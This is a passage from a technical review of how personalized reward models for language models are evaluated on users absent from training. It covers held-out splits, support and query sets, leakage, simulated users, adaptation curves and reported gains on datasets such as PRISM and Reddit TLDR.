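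Poddar and colleagues tried to approximate new users by reversing some of the answers given to the encoder. The method still beat the population model with 25% of the answers reversed and matched it at 50%, when the answers carry no information. They presented this as a guide to how the method would perform for people with similar preferences who answer somewhat differently. However, reversing answers only adds noise to a known user's data, and the scored comparisons still follow that user's original preferences.

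The test doesn't show how either method would serve a fifth person who cares equally about honesty and helpfulness, or one who mainly wants short answers. It also can't show whether the methods would still tie on new people, since two methods can memorize four users equally well and differ on a fifth. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic and that the method relies on new users answering questions from a fixed set. Later work, including *PerSPL*, also ran the method on new users.

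### Signs of failure

Several patterns suggest that a held-out-comparisons test, or the model in it, has gone wrong:

- Training accuracy is close to 100% while test accuracy is no better than that of a model that treats everyone alike. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the method of Bose and colleagues on Community Alignment, it scored 99.5% in training and 61% in testing. The pretrained reward model that supplied the description of each response scored 64% with the same scores for everyone. Their own model, with stronger penalties on large weights, scored 72.5% in training and 67% in testing.
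- Test accuracy falls as the number of shared functions grows. With one function, the same method was 0.4 points below the pretrained model, and with five or more it was about 3 points below. The extra functions gave it more room to memorize.
- The gain shrinks sharply when the tester holds out whole prompts instead of single comparisons. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how much the model had memorized.
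- The gain is no larger than the variation between runs with different random starting values.
- Test accuracy is implausibly high for human choices. Eldagla and colleagues saw about 98% on PRISM data and traced it to the software that prepared the text, which left brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses only. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%.

Holding out data did not protect against the formatting error, because the stray marks were also in the test comparisons. Reading a few examples exactly as the model receives them would have exposed it. Testing how well a trivial rule predicts choices is another useful check. Eldagla and colleagues predicted choices in Community Alignment from word count alone and were right on 50.8% of 66,540 held-out comparisons, so length was not a shortcut there.

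## Testing users who were absent from training

In a held-out-users test, a test user's choices must not influence the shared parameters, the settings or the selection of data before the test begins. After that, the model may use only the user's support set.

### Dividing the people

The tester assigns each person to training, validation or test. With the 40 workers that researchers usually keep from Reddit TLDR, this could mean five groups of eight: three for training, one for validation and one for testing. The procedure is then:

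1. Set aside the validation and test users before any filtering, training or tuning that depends on people's choices.
2. Train the shared parameters on the training users with one combination of settings.
3. Fit each validation user's weights to that user's support set, score the query set, and average accuracy over the validation users.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other combinations and keep the one with the highest average.
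5. Fit weights for each test user in the same way, score the query sets once, and average over the test users.
6. Rotate the groups and start again, including the search for settings, until every worker has served once as a test user.

The test users' prompts should also be new to the model, for the same reasons as in a test of known users.

Validation users are necessary because some settings matter only for new users, such as the number of fitting steps to run on a support set and the penalty on weights that move far from their starting point. Known users get their weights from joint training, so their held-out comparisons are of little use for choosing these settings.

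Researchers often validate on users who appear in training, even when they test on new users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes a training set and a validation set that share users but not prompts, a calibration set with the new users' support comparisons, and a test set with new users and new prompts. Barreto and colleagues chose which model to adapt by its error on a random 10% of the training examples. Both procedures keep test users from influencing the choice, but they favor the model that best predicts known users. That model may not be the best for new users, because accuracy on known users can rise while accuracy on new users falls.

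### Tuning on the test users

Suppose a tester tries 33 equally good combinations of settings and scores each on the test users. If random error moves each score by about 1 point, reporting the highest score will overstate the true accuracy by about 2 points on average.

Gains on new users are often small. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to adapt quickly to new users, and it beat a population model by 1.0 point on new PRISM users. They split users into only two groups, known and new, and chose the number of training passes by "held-out evaluation on each dataset". They do not specify whose comparisons that evaluation used.

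Unequal tuning has a similar effect. If a tester tries 33 combinations for the personalized model and one for the population model, only the personalized model can benefit from picking a combination that scores well by chance. Both models need the same search on the same validation users.

Information about new users can also reach the model in less obvious ways:

- **Earlier tuning.** Eldagla and colleagues report one search for settings, on validation comparisons from their sample of 200 Community Alignment annotators. They then took 140 of the 200 as known users and 60 as new ones. The 60 were new to the shared functions but had apparently contributed to the choice of settings. This could only have helped the personalized model, and adapting to the 60 brought no gain anyway, so the leak does not undermine the result.
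- **Unlabeled data.** On Chatbot Arena, the unlabeled responses that the method in *PerSPL* learns from come from the users' unused comparisons, including those of the new users. The shared parameters can therefore reflect new users' prompts, though not their choices.
- **Pretrained models.** Many of these experiments build on a frozen reward model that another group trained. Removing a person from the training file does not remove that person's choices from the frozen model, so the tester has to check what data its developers used.

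### What repeated divisions measure

Bose et al. and Cai et al. each repeated their experiments over 20 random divisions of the users, and *PerSPL* reports five runs. Repetition shows how much a result depends on which users fell into which group, but it does not increase the number of users tested.

The arithmetic is simple when half the people are new users. Let S be the standard deviation of accuracy across the 40 Reddit workers. The mean over a random 20 of them has variance

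(S²/20) · (1 − 20/40) = S²/40

The second factor appears because the 20 workers come from a fixed set of 40. If those 40 are a random sample of possible workers, S²/40 is also the variance of the mean over all 40. The standard deviation between divisions is therefore roughly the standard error for a claim about other workers, and it would be a mistake to divide it by √20 to account for the 20 divisions.

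Cai and colleagues found that a pretrained reward model with no further training scored 62.6% on the new Reddit users, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across splits. The 95% margin for other workers like these is therefore about 1.6 points. Dividing by √20 would reduce it to less than 0.4 points.

To compare two models, the tester should compute the difference in accuracy for each new user and then the uncertainty of the average difference, because some users are hard for both models to predict. *PerSPL* reports intervals for paired differences, but it resamples the five runs rather than the users. Its Chatbot Arena results also give pooled accuracy for two of the older methods and the mean over users for the rest, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

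An average can also hide users the model serves badly. Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, which was 37.9% for new PRISM users, against 64.9% overall. Part of this difference is noise. Even if a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each had 15 scored comparisons, measured accuracy for the worst tenth would be about 43%. A tester can avoid this bias by identifying the worst-served users from one half of their query sets and reporting accuracy on the other half.

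### Who counts as a new user

The groups that researchers call new users differ greatly in size and origin.

| Data | People included | Known users | New users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR | Workers with at least 50 annotations | 20 | 20 | Bose and colleagues |
| PRISM | Participants with at least six dialogues | 643 | 643 | Bose and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Voters with at least 25 training comparisons | 19 | 19 | *PerSPL* |
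| Community Alignment | A sample of annotators with at least 50 comparisons in English | 140 | 60 | Eldagla and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 1,000 | 1,000 | Bose and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 100 | 100 | *PerSPL* |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated users, from human ratings of five qualities | 50 | 50 | *PerSPL* |
| UltraFeedback | Simulated users, from 13 measurable features | 20 to 100 | 500 | Barreto and colleagues |

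The PRISM filter removes about one participant in seven. The Chatbot Arena filter keeps 38 people, which would be about one in 350 of the 13,383 voters in the release that Ryan and colleagues used. The Reddit workers, by contrast, averaged about 4,000 comparisons each in the count by Bose and colleagues. The 50 support comparisons were about 1% of a worker's history, but few chatbot users will ever supply that many.

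Testers must require a minimum number of comparisons per user, because each new user needs enough for both a support set and a query set. But this filter uses information that a provider would not have when someone joins, since nobody knows yet whether that person will cast 40 votes or two. People who leave early may have different tastes from those who stay, and may even leave because the answers disappointed them, which a test on active users cannot detect.

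Requiring fewer comparisons from each new user would help. A person with 12 support comparisons and three scored ones can contribute to the average if there are many such people, whereas *PerSPL* requires about 31 in total. However, if new users are less active than those seen in training, the accuracy gap between the two groups partly reflects that difference. Reporting accuracy separately for people with short and long histories shows this.

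### New people from the same source

Known and new users in these datasets were also recruited the same way. The Reddit workers in both groups were paid to judge summaries for the same project, and the PRISM participants all joined the same study. A random split therefore tests the model on people who were absent from its training data but are typical of the people in it.

Eldagla and colleagues ran two experiments that show how much testing on users absent from training could matter. In the first, they divided 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a population model to each. On one half's held-out comparisons, that half's own model scored 67.2% and the other half's model scored 67.0%. In the second, they fitted a population model to PRISM and tested it on Community Alignment. It scored 59.8%, compared with 70.5% for a model fitted to Community Alignment and 63.6%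 for the pretrained reward model that both started from.

Changing the people within one study thus lowered performance by 0.2 points, while changing the study lowered it by 10.7 points and left the model worse than it was before any fitting. The two studies differ in their prompts, responses and methods of collecting preferences as well as in their people, so the 10.7 points cannot all be due to taste. Both experiments used population models, so they do not show whether a few comparisons from each new user would have recovered the loss.

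### Splitting by country, group or date

A tester can deliberately choose new users who are less like the training users. With Community Alignment, one could train on four of the five countries, test on the fifth, and rotate. The baseline should be a random split with the same numbers of training and test users. If accuracy were 66% on a random set of new users and 61% on users from a new country, the 5-point difference would be the drop from the country being new, on top of any drop from the users being new.

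Annotators in different countries may write in different languages, so differences between countries may not reflect taste alone. With only five countries, even a precise result for each would support only a weak claim about a sixth. PRISM averages only 20 participants per country of birth, so a tester would have to hold out whole regions rather than single countries. Testers can also hold out any other recorded group, such as an age range.

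Splitting users by date would mean training on people who joined before a cutoff and testing on those who joined later. This matches the situation of a provider between two training runs, who also faces any changes in chatbots or topics after the cutoff.

Two experiments come close to this kind of test. In a simulation, Barreto and colleagues kept the mix of tastes among new users fixed and varied it among the training users. When the two mixes differed, accuracy fell for both their adaptive model and the population model, but much more for the population model. The population model's accuracy also fell further as the training users disagreed more with one another, while the adaptive model's did not.

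The other experiment used real people as the new users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* trained shared functions on simulated users and then tested them with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 30 comparisons, and the first 15 were used to fit that volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one answer came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a version personalized with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

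If the 420 scored choices had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 4.5 points rather than 9.6, which suggests that some volunteers benefited much more than others. The volunteers differed from the training users far more than two halves of a dataset differ from each other. But the experiment compared personalized answers with GPT-4o's default answers rather than with answers that a population reward model would have favored, so some of the preference may reflect qualities that nearly everyone likes.

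### Simulated users from one mixture

A tester can simulate as many new users as needed, but how much they differ from the training users depends on how they are generated. In PersonalLLM, each user has positive weights on the ten reward models that add up to 1, and a parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. PersonalLLM generates known and new users in the same way.

In the setting that Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", α is 0.001, and about 96% of users put at least 99% of their weight on a single reward model. The 1,000 known users therefore include about 100 who closely match each reward model, and almost every new user also matches one. The model needs only to identify which of ten familiar types a new user belongs to. In the most mixed setting, with α at 0.1, about 77% of users still put more than half their weight on one reward model. Even with only 100 known users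 at the lowest α, the chance that any of the ten types is missing from training is about one in 4,000.

These users are also easier to predict than people. For each prompt, Bose and colleagues paired the simulated user's highest- and lowest-scored responses out of eight. This excludes close calls, and the simulated user always chooses consistently. Accuracy can therefore approach 100%, which leaves little room for a difference between known and new users. *PerSPL* notes that its PersonalLLM results are close to this ceiling, and in one experiment it reverses 20% of the labels to make room for differences.

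Other simulations share the problem. HelpSteer2 is a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *PerSPL* simulates each user with random positive weights on those five ratings, so no user can dislike verbosity. In the simulated dataset that *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduces, each user has two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. The traits come from seven attributes with two opposite traits each, which gives 84 possible users. A new user only combines two traits that other users already have.

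A dataset's name can also hide where the choices came from. The same researchers needed many judgments of each prompt, which PRISM does not have, so they collected 50 judgments per PRISM prompt from a language model playing different users. Their PRISM results measure how well the method predicts the language model's choices, and are not comparable with results on the choices PRISM participants made.

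### Five hundred users with thirteen tastes

Barreto and colleagues built simulated users who vary more. They defined 13 features of a response that a program can compute, including its length, its shares of adverbs and vowels, and how many of its words repeat the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. A user always prefers the response with the higher total of liked features minus disliked ones.

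In the standard setup, each user had a 70% chance of liking each feature, and 60 users supplied the training choices. The researchers then drew 500 new users the same way. Only about 5% of these would match a training user on all 13 features, so the model could not succeed just by finding an identical training user. The model also had to learn its own shared functions, because the researchers did not give it the 13 features.

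Each new user's weights were fitted to a few examples, and accuracy was measured on separate test prompts. The population model scored 62.6%. The table gives the adapted model's accuracy, with 99% intervals over five runs.

| Adaptation examples per new user | Accuracy | Gain over the population model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.5% ± 1.8 | 8 points |
| 30 | 76.6% ± 7.9 | 14 points |
| 50 | 77.7% ± 3.3 | 15 points |

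The intervals at 30 and 50 examples overlap too much to tell whether the last 20 examples helped. The interval at 30 may be wide because all 500 users appear to have judged the same support examples in each run. An unlucky draw of examples would then hurt the results for every user, and adding more users would not average it out.

The researchers gave other methods the same ten examples. Refitting the last layer of the population model to each new user scored 62.9%, no better than the unchanged model. The features the population model had learned from pooled choices were therefore a poor basis for telling users apart. Two networks with more parameters to fit scored 55.4% and 52.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than guessing when given the ten examples in their prompts. Newer language models might do better, and the results may not apply to real people,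 few of whom choose answers by their share of vowels.

The new users in this experiment have tastes that appeared in training, but in new combinations. Among the 60 training users, some almost certainly like each feature and others dislike it, so the training choices contain information about every taste a new user can have. No test user is like Chloe, who cares only about a quality that no training user cared about.

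### Leaving out one reward model

A second design by Barreto and colleagues comes closer to Chloe's case. They used eight public reward models as the users on UltraFeedback, and PersonalLLM's own ten reward models as the users on PersonalLLM. In each round they trained on all but one reward model, then adapted to the missing one with 50 examples. The new user is a source of preferences that had no part in training. In the experiments of Bose and colleagues, each PersonalLLM user is instead a blend of ten sources that were all used in training. In most rounds of the Barreto design, the adapted model matched or significantly beat both the population model and the version with a refitted last layer.

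The held-out reward model may still closely resemble some of those used in training. Six of the eight on UltraFeedback come in pairs from the same developers, and all eight learned from human preference data, so they tend to agree. To counter this, the researchers kept only the examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. The majority then includes at most five of the eight, so a model that always follows it matches the average reward model at most 62.5% of the time. This filtering makes personalization look more useful than it would be on ordinary prompts, where people agree more often.

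The filter was also applied before the rounds began, so each held-out reward model's votes helped decide which examples were in its own test. A stricter version would choose examples using only the training reward models. With eight or ten possible new users, repeating the training many times makes the result for each one more precise, but it doesn't show how the method would do on users outside that group.

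## Using a new user's first few comparisons at test time

In nearly all published held-out-users tests, the model learns from a support set before scoring starts. The result depends on how the model learns and how many comparisons the set contains.

### What "unseen" usually means

The terms "support set" and "query set" come from meta-learning, the study of models that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. Cai and colleagues apply them to reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) calls the same two parts the reference set and the target set.

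Cai and colleagues define "unseen users" as people who are absent from training but supply a few examples at test time. The other papers in this section use the term the same way. The method in *PerSPL* cannot work without such examples, because it needs some of each user's choices to calibrate that user's scores.

In the zero-shot case, the support set is empty, so the model uses a default, such as the population model or the average weights of known users. All new users then get the same score for the same response, unless the system has other information about them. A result for unseen users with 50 support comparisons therefore does not measure how well the model performs on a person's first visit.

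### Refitting only the user's weights

The most direct way to adapt a weighted-sum model is to keep the shared functions frozen and fit the new user's weights to the support set. Bose and colleagues do this, as do Barreto and colleagues. For support comparison j, let dⱼ₁ be the amount by which the chosen response beats the rejected one on the first shared function, dⱼ₂ the amount on the second, and so on. The new weights are those that minimize

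Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−(w₁·dⱼ₁ + w₂·dⱼ₂ + … + wₖ·dⱼₖ)))

Each term in the sum is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for one comparison in the support set. Bose and colleagues again require the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. The sum is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the weights, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Suppose the shared functions are brevity and warmth. Chloe's weights are then w for brevity and 1 − w for warmth. Her support set grows one comparison at a time:

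1. Chloe picks an answer that is 2 higher on brevity and 1 lower on warmth. The model gives it a lead of 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. The penalty falls as w rises, so the best fit is w = 1. After one choice, the model ignores warmth completely.
2. She picks an answer that is 1 lower on brevity and 2 higher on warmth. Its lead is 2 − 3w. The total penalty is smallest when the two leads are equal, which gives w = 0.5.
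3. She makes another choice with the same differences as the first. The minimum now satisfies 2/(1 + exp(3w − 1)) = 1/(1 + exp(2 − 3w)), which gives w = 0.69.

The total penalty for the three choices confirms this answer. It is 2.75 at w = 0, 1.42 at w = 0.5, 1.32 at w = 0.69 and 1.57 at w = 1. At w = 0.69, the model gives Chloe's first and third choices a probability of 74% each, and her second 49%.

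Her weight on brevity was 1 after the first comparison, 0.5 after the second and 0.69 after the third. With a single comparison, this method always puts all the weight on whichever function most favors the chosen answer. If the weights were unrestricted and some weights fit the support set perfectly, doubling those weights would always lower the penalty. They would then grow without limit unless the developer also penalized large weights or stopped the fitting early.

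Some comparisons also carry no information. If Chloe picks an answer that is 1 higher on both brevity and warmth, its lead is w + (1 − w) = 1 for every w, so the choice cannot affect the fit. Ten comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees may be less informative about Chloe than two on which people differ.

*PerSPL* begins with the same kind of refit, then also trains on responses that nobody has judged. It uses the support set to estimate, from a response's score, how likely the user would be to choose it, and labels the unjudged responses for which this estimate is confident. Because the labels come from the model's own estimates, an error in the user's weights can reinforce itself. In four settings, adding the unjudged responses raised accuracy on new users by 0 to 0.6 points.

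### One step from a learned starting point

Refitting from scratch ignores what the known users reveal about typical weights. Cai and colleagues instead learn a shared starting point, w₀, and move a new user's weights a short distance from it:

w_new = w₀ − α · (gradient of the support-set penalty at w₀)

The number α sets the step size. For one comparison the gradient is −(1 − p)·d, where p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice and d is the list of differences between the two responses. The step therefore moves the weights toward the qualities of the chosen response, and further when p is low.

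If w₀ is 0.5 for both functions, the model gives Chloe's first choice a probability of 62%. With α = 0.1, one step changes her weights to 0.58 for brevity and 0.46 for warmth, and the probability rises to 67%. The full refit would have raised it to 88% from that one choice.

Training imitates this procedure. For each known user, the researchers set aside 10% of the training comparisons as a support set, take one step from w₀ on that set, and measure the penalty on the other 90%. They then adjust w₀ and the shared functions to reduce this penalty, with extra emphasis on the users for whom it is highest. The support sets are smaller in training than in the test. With 100 comparisons per known Reddit worker, each support set has ten comparisons in training, compared with 50 for each new worker in the test.

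Cai and colleagues also trained a version that fits each user's weights separately, without the learned starting point. On new PRISM users it scored 63.1%, below both the full method (64.9%) and the population model (64.2%), which does not personalize at all.

The optimizer also affects how far one step moves the weights. Cai and colleagues use Adam, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so its first step changes every weight by almost exactly the learning rate. On PRISM that rate is 0.001 and the model has two weights. If Adam starts afresh for each user, the support set only determines whether each weight goes up or down by 0.001, so every new user gets one of four possible pairs of weights. The effect on predictions depends on the scale of the shared functions, but with only four pairs the model can make few fine distinctions between people.

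### Running an encoder once

An encoder, like the one Poddar and colleagues trained, needs no fitting at test time. Lee and colleagues combine an encoder with a weighted-sum model. Their encoder reads each support comparison separately and outputs a position in a 64-dimensional space, together with a variance that expresses how uncertain the position is. The model then merges these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. In one dimension, with positions m₁ to mₙ and variances s₁ to sₙ:

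merged variance s = 1 / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

merged position m = s · (m₁/s₁ + … + mₙ/sₙ)

If two comparisons have positions 1 and 3 and variances 1 and 4, the merged variance is 0.8 and the merged position is 1.4, much closer to the more certain estimate. The model compares this merged estimate with 8 or 12 shared reference points, each tied to one shared function, and gives more weight to the functions whose reference points are nearer.

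Lee and colleagues argue that the variance reflects both how little data a person has supplied and how varied that person's preferences are. The formula supports the first claim better than the second. The merged variance would still be 0.8 if both positions were 1, so conflicting choices do not by themselves increase it. The encoder processes each comparison separately, so it can only assign uncertainty to individual comparisons.

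Running the encoder takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by gradient steps. For a million users, the encoder would take 10 minutes and the other methods about 23 to 32 hours. These times exclude the language model's processing of the support comparisons, which all of these methods require.

### Averaging similar known users

In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) train a network on a graph that connects users to the responses they chose or rejected. This gives each known user an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the person's tastes. To get an embedding for a new user, they average the embeddings of known users who preferred at least one response that the new user also preferred, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices agree with the new user's actual ones.

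Suppose Ana and Ben both qualify, and Chloe picks response A from the earlier example. The model gave Ana an 86% chance of picking A, and Ben a 12% chance. At the simplest setting of the method, the weights are proportional to these probabilities, so Chloe's embedding is 88% Ana's and 12% Ben's. If Chloe makes a second choice that the model also gave Ana an 86% chance of making and Ben a 12% chance, Ana's share rises to 98%. Ana's share equals the probability that Chloe is Ana rather than Ben, given her choices, if both were equally likely at the start.

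In an experiment reported by Choi and colleagues, simulated users had four kinds of taste, and each new user supplied 16 comparisons. The weighted average reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for a plain average, 59.2% for an embedding fitted to the new user's comparisons, and 55.7% for the population model.

A blend can only reproduce tastes that known users have, so this method could not represent a user like Chloe who cares only about sources. It also requires newcomers to judge some of the same responses as known users. Choi and colleagues ensure this by having everyone answer questions from a fixed survey of 25,993 pairs. In PRISM, where every prompt has a single annotator, the method would normally have no neighbors to average for a newcomer.

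### Conditioning on a written profile

A language model can also adapt to a user by reading a sample of their earlier choices. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model uses this sample to write a description of the user, turns the description into weighted criteria for the current prompt, and scores each response against them. Repeating this several times and averaging the scores reduces the effect of one bad description. The system also finds similar users, scores the responses as if for each of them, and adds the average of those scores to the original user's score.

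This method can also use preferences that a user states outright, such as a wish for concise answers, so a new user who has made no comparisons could still get personalized scores. Testing this case involves an empty support set but is not strictly zero-shot, so the tester should report what the user was asked.

A model's input length limits how much history this approach can use. Cai and colleagues left the method of Ryan and colleagues out of their adaptation curves because the full set of examples didn't fit. Retrieving only a few relevant examples is simpler. Dong and colleagues put the three most relevant earlier comparisons in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter language model, but its accuracy was close to chance. They suspect the model was too small to pick up on subtle preferences, and current models are far more capable.

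### How many comparisons each person supplies

Testers often give known and new users of the same dataset different amounts of data.

| Data | Training comparisons per known user | Support comparisons per new user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 45 | 9 | Bose and colleagues |
| Reddit TLDR | 100 or 150 | 50 | Bose and colleagues |
| PRISM | 3.84 on average | 3.87 on average | Bose and colleagues |
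| PRISM | 9.1 on average | 9.6 on average | Lee and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 50 | 10 | *PerSPL* |
| Chatbot Arena | 25 | 12 | *PerSPL* |
| UltraFeedback (simulated users) | 8 or 16 | 8 or 16 | Choi and colleagues |

The two PRISM rows show that papers using the same dataset can have different numbers of comparisons from each new user. Lee and colleagues form a comparison from every exchange by pairing the highest- and lowest-rated responses. Bose and colleagues have less than half as many, roughly one for each conversation they assign to training. An accuracy for new PRISM users may therefore be based on about four comparisons per user or about ten.

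Unequal budgets make it hard to interpret the difference between the two tests. On PersonalLLM, a known user's weights come from 45 comparisons and a new user's from nine. If the model does worse on new users, the reason may be that their tastes are unfamiliar, or that it has a fifth as much data about each of them. A tester can separate these causes by scoring both groups at both budgets, as in this invented example:

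| | Weights from 9 comparisons | Weights from 45 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Known users | 92% | 94% |
| New users | 90% | 93% |

Half of the 4-point gap that a report would usually give between seen users (94%) and unseen users (90%) comes from the unseen users having fewer comparisons, and half comes from their being new. When users in both groups have 45 comparisons each, the gap is only 1 point.

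To fill the upper left cell, the tester discards each known user's learned weights and fits new ones to nine comparisons. These should come from outside the training data, because the shared functions have already been fit to the training comparisons and may explain them unusually well, leading to poor estimates of the weights. Fitting new users on 45 comparisons requires longer histories, which are easy to simulate but often impossible to get from real users.

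The known users' budget also affects new users' scores, because it determines how well the shared parameters can be trained. When Bose and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 150 comparisons per known Reddit worker, the population model's accuracy on new workers rose from 60.0% to 64.3%. The population model ignores support sets, so the new workers' own comparisons could not have caused the rise. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the same increase added only 0.4 points.

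### Rules for using the support set

- **Keep the query set separate.** All of a new user's comparisons on one prompt should go into either the support set or the query set, for the same reason that they stay together in a test of known users.
- **Fix the settings first.** The tester should choose the settings for fitting on validation users. It is tempting to stop the fitting where query accuracy peaks, but a live service has no query set to consult. *PerSPL* avoids this by training for a set number of passes and always reporting the last version of the model.
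- **Give every method the same data.** Each method should receive the same support comparisons and face the same query comparisons. This is easy to break for practical reasons. One older method in the *PerSPL* experiments skips long examples, so the researchers scored it on 555 of the 571 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Cai and colleagues scored the method of Ryan and colleagues on a random quarter of each person's test comparisons because it was slow.
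- **Draw several support sets.** The three-comparison example shows how far one choice can move the weights. Bose and colleagues repeated the draw 20 times for each support size. The tester should draw separately for each user, and average over the draws before computing the uncertainty across users.
- **Start the curve at zero comparisons.** An adaptation curve shows accuracy on the query set as the support set grows. The first point should be the same model with its default weights. The population model belongs on the chart too, as a horizontal line.

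To plot accuracy against the number of support comparisons, the tester can shuffle each user's available comparisons once per draw and use the first one, the first three, the first ten and so on, so that each point adds data to the previous one. The query set must stay the same at every point, because otherwise a change in accuracy could come from easier or harder query comparisons.

### What the published curves show

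Bose and colleagues report that, on every dataset, their method's accuracy on new users rose steadily with the number of support comparisons. Poddar and colleagues' method barely improved, because its encoder's description of a person hardly changed with more comparisons.

Cai and colleagues ran many of the same methods on PRISM and Reddit and found a different ranking. Accuracy rose with more examples for all methods, and the method of Poddar and colleagues did well throughout. The method of Bose and colleagues improved noticeably only with larger support sets. Cai and colleagues suggest that fitting new weights is hard with little data, which is consistent with the jumps in Chloe's weights. Each group used its own implementations, so their disagreement shows how much these rankings depend on who runs the baselines.

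Lee and colleagues varied the support set from one to nine comparisons on PRISM. Their encoder led at every size, and its lead over the nearest competitor was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single comparison. With each user's full support set, about ten comparisons, the lead was 0.8 points. They take the larger lead at one comparison as evidence that the encoder infers preferences well from very little data. But one comparison gives little information about a person, and they report no result with zero comparisons, so the lead could equally come from shared functions that predict everyone's choices better.

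*PerSPL* reports that, for simulated HelpSteer2 users, raising the support set from 10 to 50 comparisons per new user increased its method's accuracy from 65.51% to 66.03%. The method's lead over that of Cai and colleagues grew from 0.81 to 1.33 points, so theirs stayed at 64.70%.

The true effect on new users may be somewhat larger. In a separate table for the same dataset, *PerSPL* scores 66.0% on known users and 65.0% on new ones with 10 support comparisons. The average, 65.5%, matches the start of the curve. If the curve shows this average, the score for known users could not have changed, so new users gained about 1 point, still a small gain for 40 more comparisons.

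Dong and colleagues tested much larger support sets of 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per new user. Their study covers eight methods on three datasets, and the new-user experiment uses simulated users from PersonalLLM. Many of the methods have no way to handle a new user, so they added two simple procedures for this. One copies the reward model of the most similar known user. The other trains the population model for one more pass on the new user's comparisons.

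Both performed clearly worse than Group Preference Optimization, a method that trains a small network to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones. With 30 to 300 comparisons, it came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on each user's full data of about 100,000 comparisons. But these users always choose consistently, so each of their comparisons is more informative than a real person's, and 300 comparisons is far more than most people would supply.

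In Dong and colleagues' experiments, copying the most similar user's model was only slightly better than using the population model. They had only eight distinct users, so even the closest match could be a poor one. Weighted averaging succeeded in Choi and colleagues' experiments, but their 10,000 known users shared just four kinds of taste. The newcomers had the same four, so each had thousands of perfect matches. Matching works better when the known users cover the range of tastes more densely.

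Adapting a reward model to a user can also make it worse at things the query set doesn't test. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it to individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Its safety and reasoning scores stayed about the same after fine-tuning on the Reddit data, but fell by up to 20% on the two synthetic datasets, where users disagree more. They call this drop the "personalization tax". It may be smaller for new users, because the users in this study were known and had plenty of data, and refitting a few weights changes a model much less than fine-tuning all of it. A tester can still check for this by scoring each adapted model on a general benchmark as well as on the query set.

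### First comparisons and random comparisons

A real service adapts to the first comparisons a new user makes, but most tests draw the support set at random from a longer history. Bose and colleagues took 50 support comparisons at random from half of each new Reddit worker's history, which averaged about 4,000 comparisons. If they also split the histories at random, on average fewer than one of the 50 was among the worker's first 50. Zhang and colleagues' system uses only choices made before the current prompt, but also samples them at random.

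There are several reasons to expect first comparisons to be less useful than random ones:

- A person's first ten comparisons may come from one sitting and concern one subject. Ten random ones are likely to cover more subjects.
- Newcomers may try out the system with prompts unlike their later ones, and may not yet know what to expect from its answers.
- First comparisons are always the oldest. Salemi and colleagues found that a person's most recent item was a better guide than a random one when predicting citations.
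- A random support set, like a random split for known users, can include choices made after some of the scored ones.

A user's first comparisons may also be better in some ways, for example if people judge more carefully before they get tired. None of the experiments in this section compares the two kinds of support set, so the size and direction of the difference are unknown.

With dated comparisons, it would be simple to measure how much random draws overstate the model's accuracy. The tester would reserve each new user's latest 20% of comparisons as the query set, then adapt one version of the model to the user's first ten comparisons and another to ten chosen at random from the earlier 80%. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, averaged over users, would be the size of the overstatement. Chatbot Arena has suitable histories, but only 38 people passed the filters in *PerSPL*,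 too few to detect a difference of one or two percentage points.

A provider can also choose a new user's first comparisons by asking everyone to judge a few prepared pairs when they join. The most useful pairs would be ones on which known users disagree. In one of Choi and colleagues' datasets, the population model was right on 74.5% of the pairs where two groups of users had the same preference, but only 49.9% of those where they differed. A test of such a service should build each support set from the prepared pairs and each query set from the person's own prompts.

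## Comparing the gains reported under the two tests

Papers on personalized reward models usually lead with the adaptation gain rather than accuracy. This gain is a method's accuracy after fitting to a user, minus the population model's accuracy on the same comparisons. Each method has separate gains on known and new users, and the two can have opposite signs. Either gain can also be wrong, as was a reported 10-point gain on PRISM.

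### One table with two rankings

Bose and colleagues published that result in April 2025. They tested their weighted-sum method, LoRe, against a population model and two older personalized methods. The older methods were Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning and PAL, which describes each person as a mixture of a few prototype tastes. The gains below are differences, in percentage points, between the accuracies Bose and colleagues published.

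| Method on PRISM | Known users | Gain | New users | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 64.0% | | 61.0% | |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | +0.6 | 58.2% | −2.8 |
| PAL | 70.8% | +6.8 | 59.0% | −2.0 |
| LoRe | 71.0% | +7.0 | 71.0% | +10.0 |

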